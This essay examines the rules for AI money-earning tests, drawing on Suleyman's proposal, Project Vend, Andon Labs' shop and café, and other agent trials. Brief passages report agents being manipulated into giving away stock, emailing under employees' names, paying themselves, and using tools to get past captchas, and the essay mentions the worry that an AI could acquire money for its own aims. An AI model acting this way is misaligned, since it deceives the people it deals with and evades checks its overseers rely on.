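# Starting capital, human help and intervention in money-earning tests of AI agents

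## What a money-earning test is and which rules it needs

A money-earning test judges an AI agent by how much money it makes from a given starting point in a real or simulated market. The best-known version comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, who in 2023 proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Since then, companies and researchers have had agents run real and simulated small businesses, such as vending machines and online shops, and have reported what the agents earned or lost. The results are hard to compare because the tests differ in what the agent starts with, how long it runs and what people may do for it.

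### Agents, scaffolds and operators

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory from one call to the next, and it stops after each answer. To run a shop, it needs software that gives it instructions, connects it to tools such as a browser or an email account, stores its notes and calls it again after every step. This software is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together are the agent.

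Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. Many developers use one word for both, and the broad sense of "scaffold" is enough for money-earning tests.

The distinction between model and agent matters more. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together. Two operators can therefore run the same model and end with different balances because one of them wrote better instructions or built a better record of stock and suppliers. The scaffold may also contain some of the operator's own business sense from the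 start, such as an instruction to avoid perishable goods.

The operator is the person or team that sets up the test, holds the accounts and can stop the agent. Operators can affect the result by adding money, answering a question, restarting the software after a crash, or choosing to end the trial during a bad week.

### How the test differs from an exam

Most AI benchmarks work like exams. Each has a set of tasks, often hundreds, with fixed inputs and a marking rule, and software marks the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents reported faults in open-source programs. According to Anthropic's guide, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. Researchers can repeat such an exam cheaply and use it to rank models.

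The exam doesn't test how tasks connect. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) criticizes single-step benchmarks for this, because they test isolated operations and so offer little insight into longer, messier workflows. An agent might write a good advertisement and answer a supplier's email well, but still order far more stock than the advertisement can sell.

Benchmark scores can also overstate or understate an agent's ability, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). If a task is specified precisely enough to be marked automatically, developers can train for it, and a high score may not carry over to ordinary work. A capable agent may also fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human or a button does not respond, and the benchmark records only the failure.

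Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations". These typically test an agent among live users and services, on one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

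A money-earning test in a real market fits most of that description. It has live customers and sets one long task, and people disagree about whether humans may step in. But it ends in a single score, the amount of money, which is as easy to quote as an exam mark but much harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues warn that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because evaluators run them only a few times and two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do.

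Anthropic's guide distinguishes the outcome of a trial, which is the final state of the world, from the transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent wrote and did. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists. In a money-earning test, the outcome is the balance. To find out how the money got there, a reader needs the transcript and a record of what the humans did.

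### Suleyman's test in 2023 and 2026

Suleyman (2023) began his essay of 14 July, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, with the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought that language models had almost passed this test, or perhaps already had, but that passing it was little evidence of what they could achieve in the world.

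His replacement is a single instruction for the AI to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with "just a $100,000 investment". Drafting a strategy would not be enough, since GPT-4, a leading model of the time, was already good at that. Suleyman expected the AI to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns, with "minimal oversight". Humans would still give approval at various points, open a bank account and sign the documents, but the AI would do the rest.

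He called this level of ability artificial capable intelligence, a stage between the chatbots of 2023 and a machine with general intelligence, and thought it could be "as little as two years away". He also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system.

Suleyman's essay describes the kind of work clearly but leaves almost everything else vague. He did not list what a human would approve. His wording would allow an operator to approve a single contract or every price change, and an operator who approved every price change could steer the whole business.

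Even the $1 million target can be read in three ways. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, which describes the version in Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, has the AI turn $100,000 of seed money into $1 million. This suggests a closing balance of $1 million, and so a gain of $900,000. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* gives the target as $1 million in profit, so the agent would have to finish with $1.1 million. "Making" $1 million can also mean reaching $1 million in sales. On that reading, an agent that spent $1.05 million on stock and advertising and sold $1 million of goods would pass despite losing half of its starting capital.

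Suleyman has also stated the target as a multiple. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from metatrends, quotes him asking whether an agent can "deliver a 10X return on investment". Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years* gives the deadline as six months rather than "a few months".

Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test in a post on X in January 2026. Agarwal reported the post on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026), and Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the test as "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?"

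This version adds the word "legally" and drops the retail platform, the deadline and the list of human acts. The omissions change the test more than the addition does. Without the platform, an agent could pass by trading shares, with no product, supplier or customer. With no deadline, it could also pass by leaving $100,000 in a fund that grows by 7% a year, which would reach $1 million in about 34 years.

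Suleyman offered the test in a three-sentence post as a milestone to watch for, so anyone who runs it has to supply the rest of the rules. Neither version specifies whether the agent may start with accounts, software or a customer list that somebody else built, whether the cost of running the model counts against the profit, or how many attempts are allowed. Neither covers what the operator may tell the agent once it has started, or what happens if the agent crashes or runs out of money. The word "legally" rules out fraud, but it does not settle whether the agent may do lawful things that a platform's terms forbid.

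### An invented case

Suppose an operator gives an agent $100,000 on 1 January. On 30 June the operator announces that the account holds $1 million, which the agent earned by selling desk lamps through an online marketplace. The agent appears to have found something people wanted, had a factory make it, and sold it at a large profit within six months.

Then the operator mentions that a human chose the lamp.

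The result still shows that the agent could negotiate with a factory, set prices, buy advertising and handle orders well enough to multiply the money by ten. But it is no longer evidence that the agent can spot an opportunity, and product research is the first task on Suleyman's list. The choice of product may also explain the profit, since a mediocre seller can do very well with an excellent lamp. Kapoor and colleagues note more generally that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless the evaluators carefully document what humans did.

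Their own trial provides an example of such a record. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, and they counted five human interventions. They attributed four to Apple's rules, their own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. Only one reflected a weakness of the agent, which had lost track of login details the team had already given it. Choosing the lamp matters more than any of these five interventions, because the human did part of the job being tested.

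The timing of the human's choice also matters. If the operator named the lamp in the opening instructions, the choice was a starting resource, like the $100,000, but if the operator suggested the lamp in March, after the agent had failed to sell umbrellas, the suggestion was an intervention.

The operator next admits that this was the twentieth attempt. Anthropic's guide describes a measure called pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. That chance rises with each attempt. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts. The result still shows that this agent, with this lamp, can reach $1 million, unless the winning run was luck, but it gives no reason to expect the same from the next attempt.

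Twenty attempts at $100,000 each put $2 million at stake. If nineteen lost everything and the twentieth ended with $1 million, the operator lost $1 million overall. If the operator also rewrote the instructions after each failure, the twentieth agent differed from the first because its instructions reflected what a human had learned from nineteen failures.

Finally, the operator says that the $1 million leaves out the cost of inference (running the model), which can be the largest expense. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which seven agents each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue and spent about $360 on real-world transactions. Inference cost about $2,800, more than the $2,100 the agents had between them at the start.

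That ratio may not hold for a larger business over six months. But if inference cost more than the lamp seller's $900,000 gain, the operator lost money even on the attempt that worked. The result still shows that the agent could do the selling, though it is unknown whether it was worth paying an agent to do it.

This last omission matters less to someone who wants early warning of what agents may soon be able to do than to someone deciding whether to put an agent in charge of a shop this year. The first reader can treat a high bill as temporary, because running costs vary with the scaffold and can fall quickly. In the iPhone trial, nearly all of the roughly $1,000 bill went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, and partway through the agent cut its running cost, unprompted, from $35 an hour to $3.

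### Five rules and three views

The operator's first announcement was true, since the account did hold $1 million, but it lacked a set of rules fixed in advance and reported with the balance. Real trials often have the same gap. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed published open-world evaluations and found that almost every one lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability.

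For money-earning tests, five rules are in dispute:

- Starting resources: how much money the agent has when the clock starts, what else it receives free of charge, and whether it pays its own inference cost.
- Time: how long the trial lasts, how many attempts the operator makes, and whether the operator reports all of them.
- Tools and conduct: what the agent may use, which ways of making money are open to it, and what it must not do even if it pays.
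- Human acts: which steps a person may perform for the agent because it cannot or may not perform them itself, such as signing a lease or filling a shelf.
- Interventions: what the operator may do after the start, from a message that reads "continue" to a restart after bankruptcy, and how the operator records and counts it.

There are three main views on how strict these rules should be. Under the most permissive, humans may sign, approve and carry things as long as the agent makes the business decisions. Examples are Project Vend, an office shop that Anthropic's Claude ran, and the vending machines in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) by the testing company Andon Labs, whose staff may restock them for a fee when an agent asks. A stricter view forbids all human help once the test starts. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*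 had this rule. Others hold that only a simulated market gives comparable results, because an operator can put every agent through the same trial several times. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation also built by Andon Labs, the score is the agent's balance at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to the research group Epoch AI's summary, *Vending-Bench 2*.

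## The view that humans may sign and approve while the agent does the work

Under the most permissive view, humans may do physical work as well as provide the signatures and approvals that Suleyman left to them. The agent still makes the business decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire. Anthropic and Andon Labs have run their shops in roughly this way.

### The case for allowing help

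Software is not a legal person, so an agent cannot sign a lease in its own name, however well it would run the shop. A test that required the signature would measure legal status rather than ability, because the best and worst agents would both fail. If the law later changed, both could pass without having improved.

Physical work raises a similar problem. A shopkeeper who breaks an arm and pays a neighbour to fill the shelves still runs the shop, because filling shelves is not the hard part of running it. An agent can't fill shelves either, but that doesn't affect whether it can spot a product that people want.

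Human founders also get help from banks, lawyers and accountants, and many hire staff as soon as they can afford to. Nobody takes this as evidence that they cannot run a business, and choosing good staff is part of the skill. An agent that is allowed to hire people has to advertise the job, judge the applicants, draw up a rota and decide what to do about someone who keeps arriving late. Allowing human labour therefore makes the test broader, and in some ways harder.

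A ban on help would also limit which businesses an agent could try. The agent could trade shares or sell software but not open a café. Companies that adopt agents already have people who can sign documents and carry things, so these companies will want to know how an agent performs with those people available.

The argument holds only if the helpers make no business decisions. One way to check is to ask whether it matters which human helps. Any adult could sign the lease or carry a crate of drinks. But if the shop would do better with an experienced shopkeeper giving the approvals, then the approver is doing part of the management.

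### Project Vend: the first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

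Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

The email tool that Claudius used to contact wholesalers sent no real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The web search was real, and Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But it never had to get a reply from a busy supplier or persuade one to take a small order. Suleyman's test included dealing with manufacturers and negotiating contracts, so phase one left out a good part of it.

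The shop still lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others joined in. Claudius bought a large batch and, having quoted prices without any research, sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. It then announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days.

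People handled the shelves, and Claudius lost money because it priced items badly and failed to learn. None of these mistakes came from its lack of legal status or hands. This supports the permissive view, because the help did not hide the agent's weaknesses, and a trial without help would have ended before anyone could see them. The division of labour broke down once, on 1 April, when Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

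Anthropic blamed many of the failures on the scaffold, and suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It thought most of them could be fixed, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It thought an agent would only have to be competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases, not perfect.

### Project Vend: phase two

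The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared on 18 December. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, instead of the older model. It had new software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so that it would always check with a human before buying.

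Two more AI agents joined the business. Clothius designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's financial requests. The business also expanded to New York and London and opened a second machine in San Francisco.

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as phase two went on. Anthropic attributes much of this to procedure. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting for a new product, and its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer delivery times.

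The chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of a sale. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour Cash.

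Anthropic's explanation is that Claudius and its supervisor, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Approval from a supervisor like that adds little. A person has different blind spots, so the human check on purchases may have added much more, although Anthropic's report does not measure its effect.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic changed the tools, the instructions and the number of shops during trading, and acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated. The customers' behaviour changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. But when Anthropic let less friendly customers, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, test the set-up, they manipulated the machine into giving away its stock and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*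 (2026).

At least one improvement came from the operator's own spending. Clothius found a way to sell some tungsten cubes at a profit, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the logos itself. In an ordinary business, the manager would be expected to propose such an investment.

Anthropic concluded that the phase-two agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Some of this support was delivering goods and stacking shelves, which the permissive view allows. The rest was getting the agents out of trouble with customers. For example, a member of staff stopped them from agreeing to an onion contract of a kind that US law has banned since 1958. Avoiding bad deals is part of the skill being tested, so supporters of the view cannot treat this second kind of help as a formality.

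### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a shop on a San Francisco street. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease and gave the space to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to "do whatever it wanted with it", in the words of a company post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, drawing on a Business Insider interview, reports that Luna had up to $100,000 to create and stock the shop, and that its only instruction was to turn a profit.

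Luna decided to sell books, prints, candles, games and branded goods, and directed the interior design. It posted the job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them, so a bad month for the agent does not put their wages at risk. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while the human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

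Soon after the shop opened, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told reporters was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put spending on the shop at about $13,000 in its first month. By mid-September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article that Slashdot quotes at length.

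If the balance keeps falling at the same rate, $40,000 in a little over five months, the rest will be gone by the spring of 2027, long before the lease ends. The shop may last longer, because some of the money presumably went on fittings and opening stock that Luna will not have to buy again. In the same week, Schäfer also reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money and that its employees were content.

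The SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The clerk at the counter was not allowed to sell him a can of Olipop soda, so he had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna told him that the shop did not sell lollipops. The shop probably lost some sales because of this arrangement. If it was a condition of the experiment and not Luna's own idea, the loss is not entirely the agent's fault.

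### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of a little over $21,000. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, managed the café, and human baristas made and served the coffee. Mona had brief instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

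Mona began well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff on LinkedIn, obtaining permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with bread and pastry suppliers. Unlike Claudius in its first month, it dealt with real wholesalers and officials, although it sometimes used the names of Andon Labs employees in its emails.

Stock control was much worse. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had dropped out of the text the model could take in.

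By May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It had therefore used more than $16,000 of the budget, and if revenue went back into the same account, total spending was nearer $22,000. Much of the money went to one-time setup, so the first month was a poor guide to whether the café could eventually cover its costs.

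Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue, not counting coffee, wages or rent. The café had been open for seven months by then, so setup costs were a much weaker explanation for its failure to make a profit.

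Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reported 50 to 80 curious customers a day in the café's first weeks. Trade had clearly fallen a long way since then, although customers and purchases are not quite the same measure, because a group of friends may pay together. The early crowds were misleading, since many of the visitors probably came to see the AI and were drawn more by the press coverage than by Mona's management.

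PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how AI managers fail, rather than as a commercial venture, and that every worker is formally on the company's payroll. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the San Francisco shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

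### When an approval is a business decision

Lukas Petersson told USA Today, as quoted by Moneywise, that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease. According to the same article, Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. Both can be true only if the team's approvals never change what Luna does.

The SFGate reporter complained that humans "rubber stamp" whatever Luna decides. Under the permissive view, this is the best case, because a person who always agrees contributes nothing to the result. A refusal, however, changes the result. Suppose Andon Labs had blocked one foolish order for $20,000 of candles. The shop would then have had $60,000 in September instead of $40,000. A third of that money would have been there because of a human's judgement, but the balance alone would not show this.

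The reason for a refusal also matters. A person who refuses to sign an illegal contract is keeping the trial within the law, as any operator must, but a person who refuses because the supplier is too expensive is making a business decision in the agent's place.

An operator can also hold a veto without using it. Mona decided what to pay the baristas, and Hanna Petersson told the news agency AFP that Andon Labs would have stepped in if the pay had been poor. She thought the pay was good, so the company let Mona's decision stand.

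Luna's first dismissal of an employee is harder to classify. In August 2026, it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given repeated warnings, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). But Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Whoever reminded it therefore contributed to the decision itself, and without the reminder the worker might not have been dismissed.

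Permits are another doubtful case. Lukas Petersson grouped them with the lease as legal matters in which the founders had helped, but he also said that Luna "sometimes struggled" with them. Mona got permits for its outdoor seating. An agent can therefore handle a permit application well or badly, unlike a signature that the law does not let it give. A human who takes over an application because the agent is struggling is making up for the agent's weakness.

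Even the physical work involves more judgement than it seems. The clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Another employee described the manager to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity".

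In Stockholm, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of the incident.

In these cases the staff used common sense, which a list of formal approvals would leave out because nobody at Andon Labs approved or refused anything. This weakens the claim that the agent decides and the humans only carry things, but the agent can still be useful as a manager. The same clerk calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off.

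### The reply that human managers have supervisors too

Defenders of these trials can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. The manager of a chain store usually cannot sign a lease. Head office approves large purchases, a personnel department reviews dismissals, and staff quietly ignore some of the manager's unreasonable instructions. People still say that the manager runs the store, so the defenders see no reason to hold an agent to a higher standard. Lukas Petersson claims in Fortune (2026) that the businesses have zero human "decision-makers", which does not rule out humans doing physical work.

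Luna also describes itself as a manager. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's thirteenth day, it writes about setting prices and dealing with vendors who stop replying, and credits Andon Labs with giving it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, particularly when that agent later forgot its own staff policy. If the shop fails, Andon Labs bears the financial loss, because it signed the lease and put up the $100,000.

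The comparison with human managers is still fair, but it shows only that an agent can be managing a shop even though someone supervises it. Suleyman's test was meant to support a larger claim, that an AI could do almost everything a founder does with minimal oversight. A person who manages a store well under a careful head office has not yet shown that they could start the chain.

To support even the smaller claim, an operator would need to compare the agent with a human manager who had the same premises, budget, staff and approvers. Plenty of new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too, so a loss alone does not show that Luna or Mona did worse than a person would have. At Andon Market, the comparison would help to separate the effect of the founders' choice of location from that of Luna's choice of stock.

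Without such a comparison, losses are easier to interpret than profits. Human help should usually raise the balance, because people stop bad orders and correct mistakes. When an agent loses money despite this help, as Luna and Mona have, that is fairly good evidence that it could not yet run the business alone. Phase two of Project Vend had much better results, but a person was checking the purchases, so the improvement is weaker evidence of what Claudius could have done without those checks.

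Andon Labs' founders believe that models will improve until human oversight is too inefficient to be practical, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, so they are aiming for full autonomy instead of automating a business gradually. In September 2026 the company offered Pion, the platform behind its shops, to outside users through a waiting list. Those users will have to decide which of an agent's steps to approve.

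If the founders are right, the most useful record from a supervised trial is what the agent tried to do, including the orders that a human blocked. Andon Labs says it aims to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm, and a blocked order can reveal such a problem as well as a completed one. In a money-earning test, this record would also let readers estimate how much of the final balance depended on humans blocking orders.

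## The view that no human may help after the start

Under a stricter view, people may prepare whatever the agent needs, such as a bank account, a computer and an email address, but only before the test starts. After that, the operator only watches. If the agent can't pay a bill or loses a password, it has to solve the problem itself or do without.

### The argument from attribution

The main argument for this rule is that once a person helps, nobody can say whose success it was. Suppose an agent finds a customer for a $50,000 order but drafts a contract with a mistake that would have driven the customer away, and a human corrects the mistake. The sale depended on both of them, so each could claim the whole $50,000, and any split would be largely arbitrary.

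People who favour human help can reply that the operator should record everything the human does, but that record wouldn't show what would have happened without the human. In the invented case of the blocked candle order, the agent might have sold half the candles, or learned from the mistake and ordered less in future, so the block may have added less than the full $20,000. To find out, the operator would have to run the agent without the human, as the strict view proposes.

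People also tend to leave out human help when they retell a result. Fortune describes the premise of the vending machine in Anthropic's office as letting an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", but in the first month of that trial, Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Even a careful log of the help doesn't inform readers who never see it, but a one-line summary is accurate if nobody helped.

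Andon Labs also has a safety reason for wanting to see agents work alone. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the company has been asking for about two years when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world by themselves. It worries, among other things, that an AI with its own aims could earn money and spend it on them. Such an AI could not count on its operator to correct its contracts, so success in a closely supervised shop is weak evidence about this danger. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes its business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

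The strict rule lets a human do what the law reserves for people, as long as it is done early. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* documents a small trial in which a human set up the accounts that an AI cannot legally open, handed over a prepaid card and "stepped back". The agent, Tally, has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. By the end of day 2, it had earned nothing. Its product was a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it would need 257 sales to reach the target. It had found another AI with a similar product, whose website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

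### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs applied the strict rule on a larger scale in Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench) and published the results on 5 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Andon Labs' Pion platform. Faisal reports that each business began with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account for taking payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could also create sub-agents to do part of the work. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

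The agents had to come up with the businesses themselves, under rules that included a ban on cold outreach and a 24-hour limit on delivery. Claude's five businesses included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow, names that suggest how much the delivery limit shaped its ideas.

All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the sales and losses Andon Labs lists for each business with the revenue Faisal reports.

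| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It had spent only about $65 per business on advertising because it had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs thought this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

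Most of Claude's revenue came from two businesses. Four reports that builders need for energy-code permits brought in $316, and two orders for funeral programmes brought in $338. The funeral business still lost $503, the most of all 15 businesses, so it must have spent about $840 of its $1,000. Claude's other four businesses lost about $128 each on average.

Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 1.7%, Claude's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced about 26 sales at 4%. At Claude's average price of $63, those sales would have brought in about $1,640, while its five businesses spent roughly $1,710. By this rough estimate, the businesses would still have lost a little money at the typical rate, even before any extra cost of serving 15 more customers.

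Andon Labs concluded that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. For Claude, the estimate supports this, at least without the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' figures leave out. The 15 businesses together spent only about $3,570 of their $15,000, so lack of money did not hold the agents back.

### One agent with an existing app

Bottleneck Labs ran two earlier trials in which agents also worked largely alone. In the first, in July 2026, the agent took over an existing business. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how the agent, nicknamed Saul and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent 24 hours in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app. The app is a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, as 褚 (2026) explains in *GPT-5.6当老板*.

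Saul had a Mac mini with administrator rights, full access to the app's code, a new email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs arranged the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human compliance checks would not delay the run. An automatic "continue" message kept the agent working. According to 褚, the full instructions included warnings that the company would close for good unless revenue and user numbers rose significantly, and that unspent money would count for nothing.

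Saul began sensibly by checking the cash, revenue and user figures, finding parts of the app to improve and making several useful code changes. It then decided that finding users mattered more than engineering, and spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app.

The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue. The balance fell by $99.50, the price of a campaign Saul had set up with a user-testing service. Saul gave the campaign's 50 testers an incentive to pay for the app, so even the five new users are poor evidence that anybody wanted it. Saul also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with a discounted subscription at $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free, which gave up any chance of revenue in the hope of more installs.

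### Seven agents with no business

In its second trial, a 72-hour run that it reported in September 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents no business. Each agent ran on a different model and had $300, its own unlocked Mac mini, a Stripe account and an email address. The agents also had browsing tools meant to get past captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software.

Most of them slept much of the time, but some developed plausible services. Saul, again running on GPT-5.6 Sol, offered to repair a company's landing page within 48 hours, but none of the 20 people it wrote to replied. Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, built a service that checked public software projects for faults. Quinn persuaded one developer to recommend the service online in exchange for a free check.

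The seven agents made 27,053 tool calls in total. Their paid advertisements appeared 76 times, and their websites drew 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became users. The only money they received was $5 that one agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself, and Bottleneck Labs did not count it.

### Preparation is help given early

The strict view depends on a sharp distinction between preparing for the trial and helping during it. It lets a person test the agent's bank card on Monday, before the start, but not repair it on Tuesday, although the two jobs are much the same.

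Setting up the equipment before the start lets the operator give every agent the same equipment, which makes the comparison between models fair. In MMM-Bench, Claude made 11 sales and Astra made none, and the bank accounts and web hosting cannot explain the difference because both agents had them. However, the test does not show how much of Claude's $698 in revenue an agent could have earned if nobody had set anything up.

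That preparation can be hard to remove entirely. Bottleneck Labs kept the agents' money with Meow, a banking company that lets software open accounts. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that an agent can create and run a business account "from scratch". But *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, by the investment firm Archetype, which tried the service, reports that the agent worked through the application by itself only until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off.

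GutCheck came with working code, an App Store listing and 61 users, so it was a much larger gift than a bank account. If Saul had earned $1,000 from it, the people who built the app would have deserved part of the credit, and attribution would still have been a problem even though nobody helped after the start.

Operators also learn from one trial to the next. Bot checks stopped Saul in July, and the agents in the second trial had tools for getting past captchas. If Bottleneck Labs chose those tools because of what happened to Saul, a human had diagnosed the problem for the later agents.

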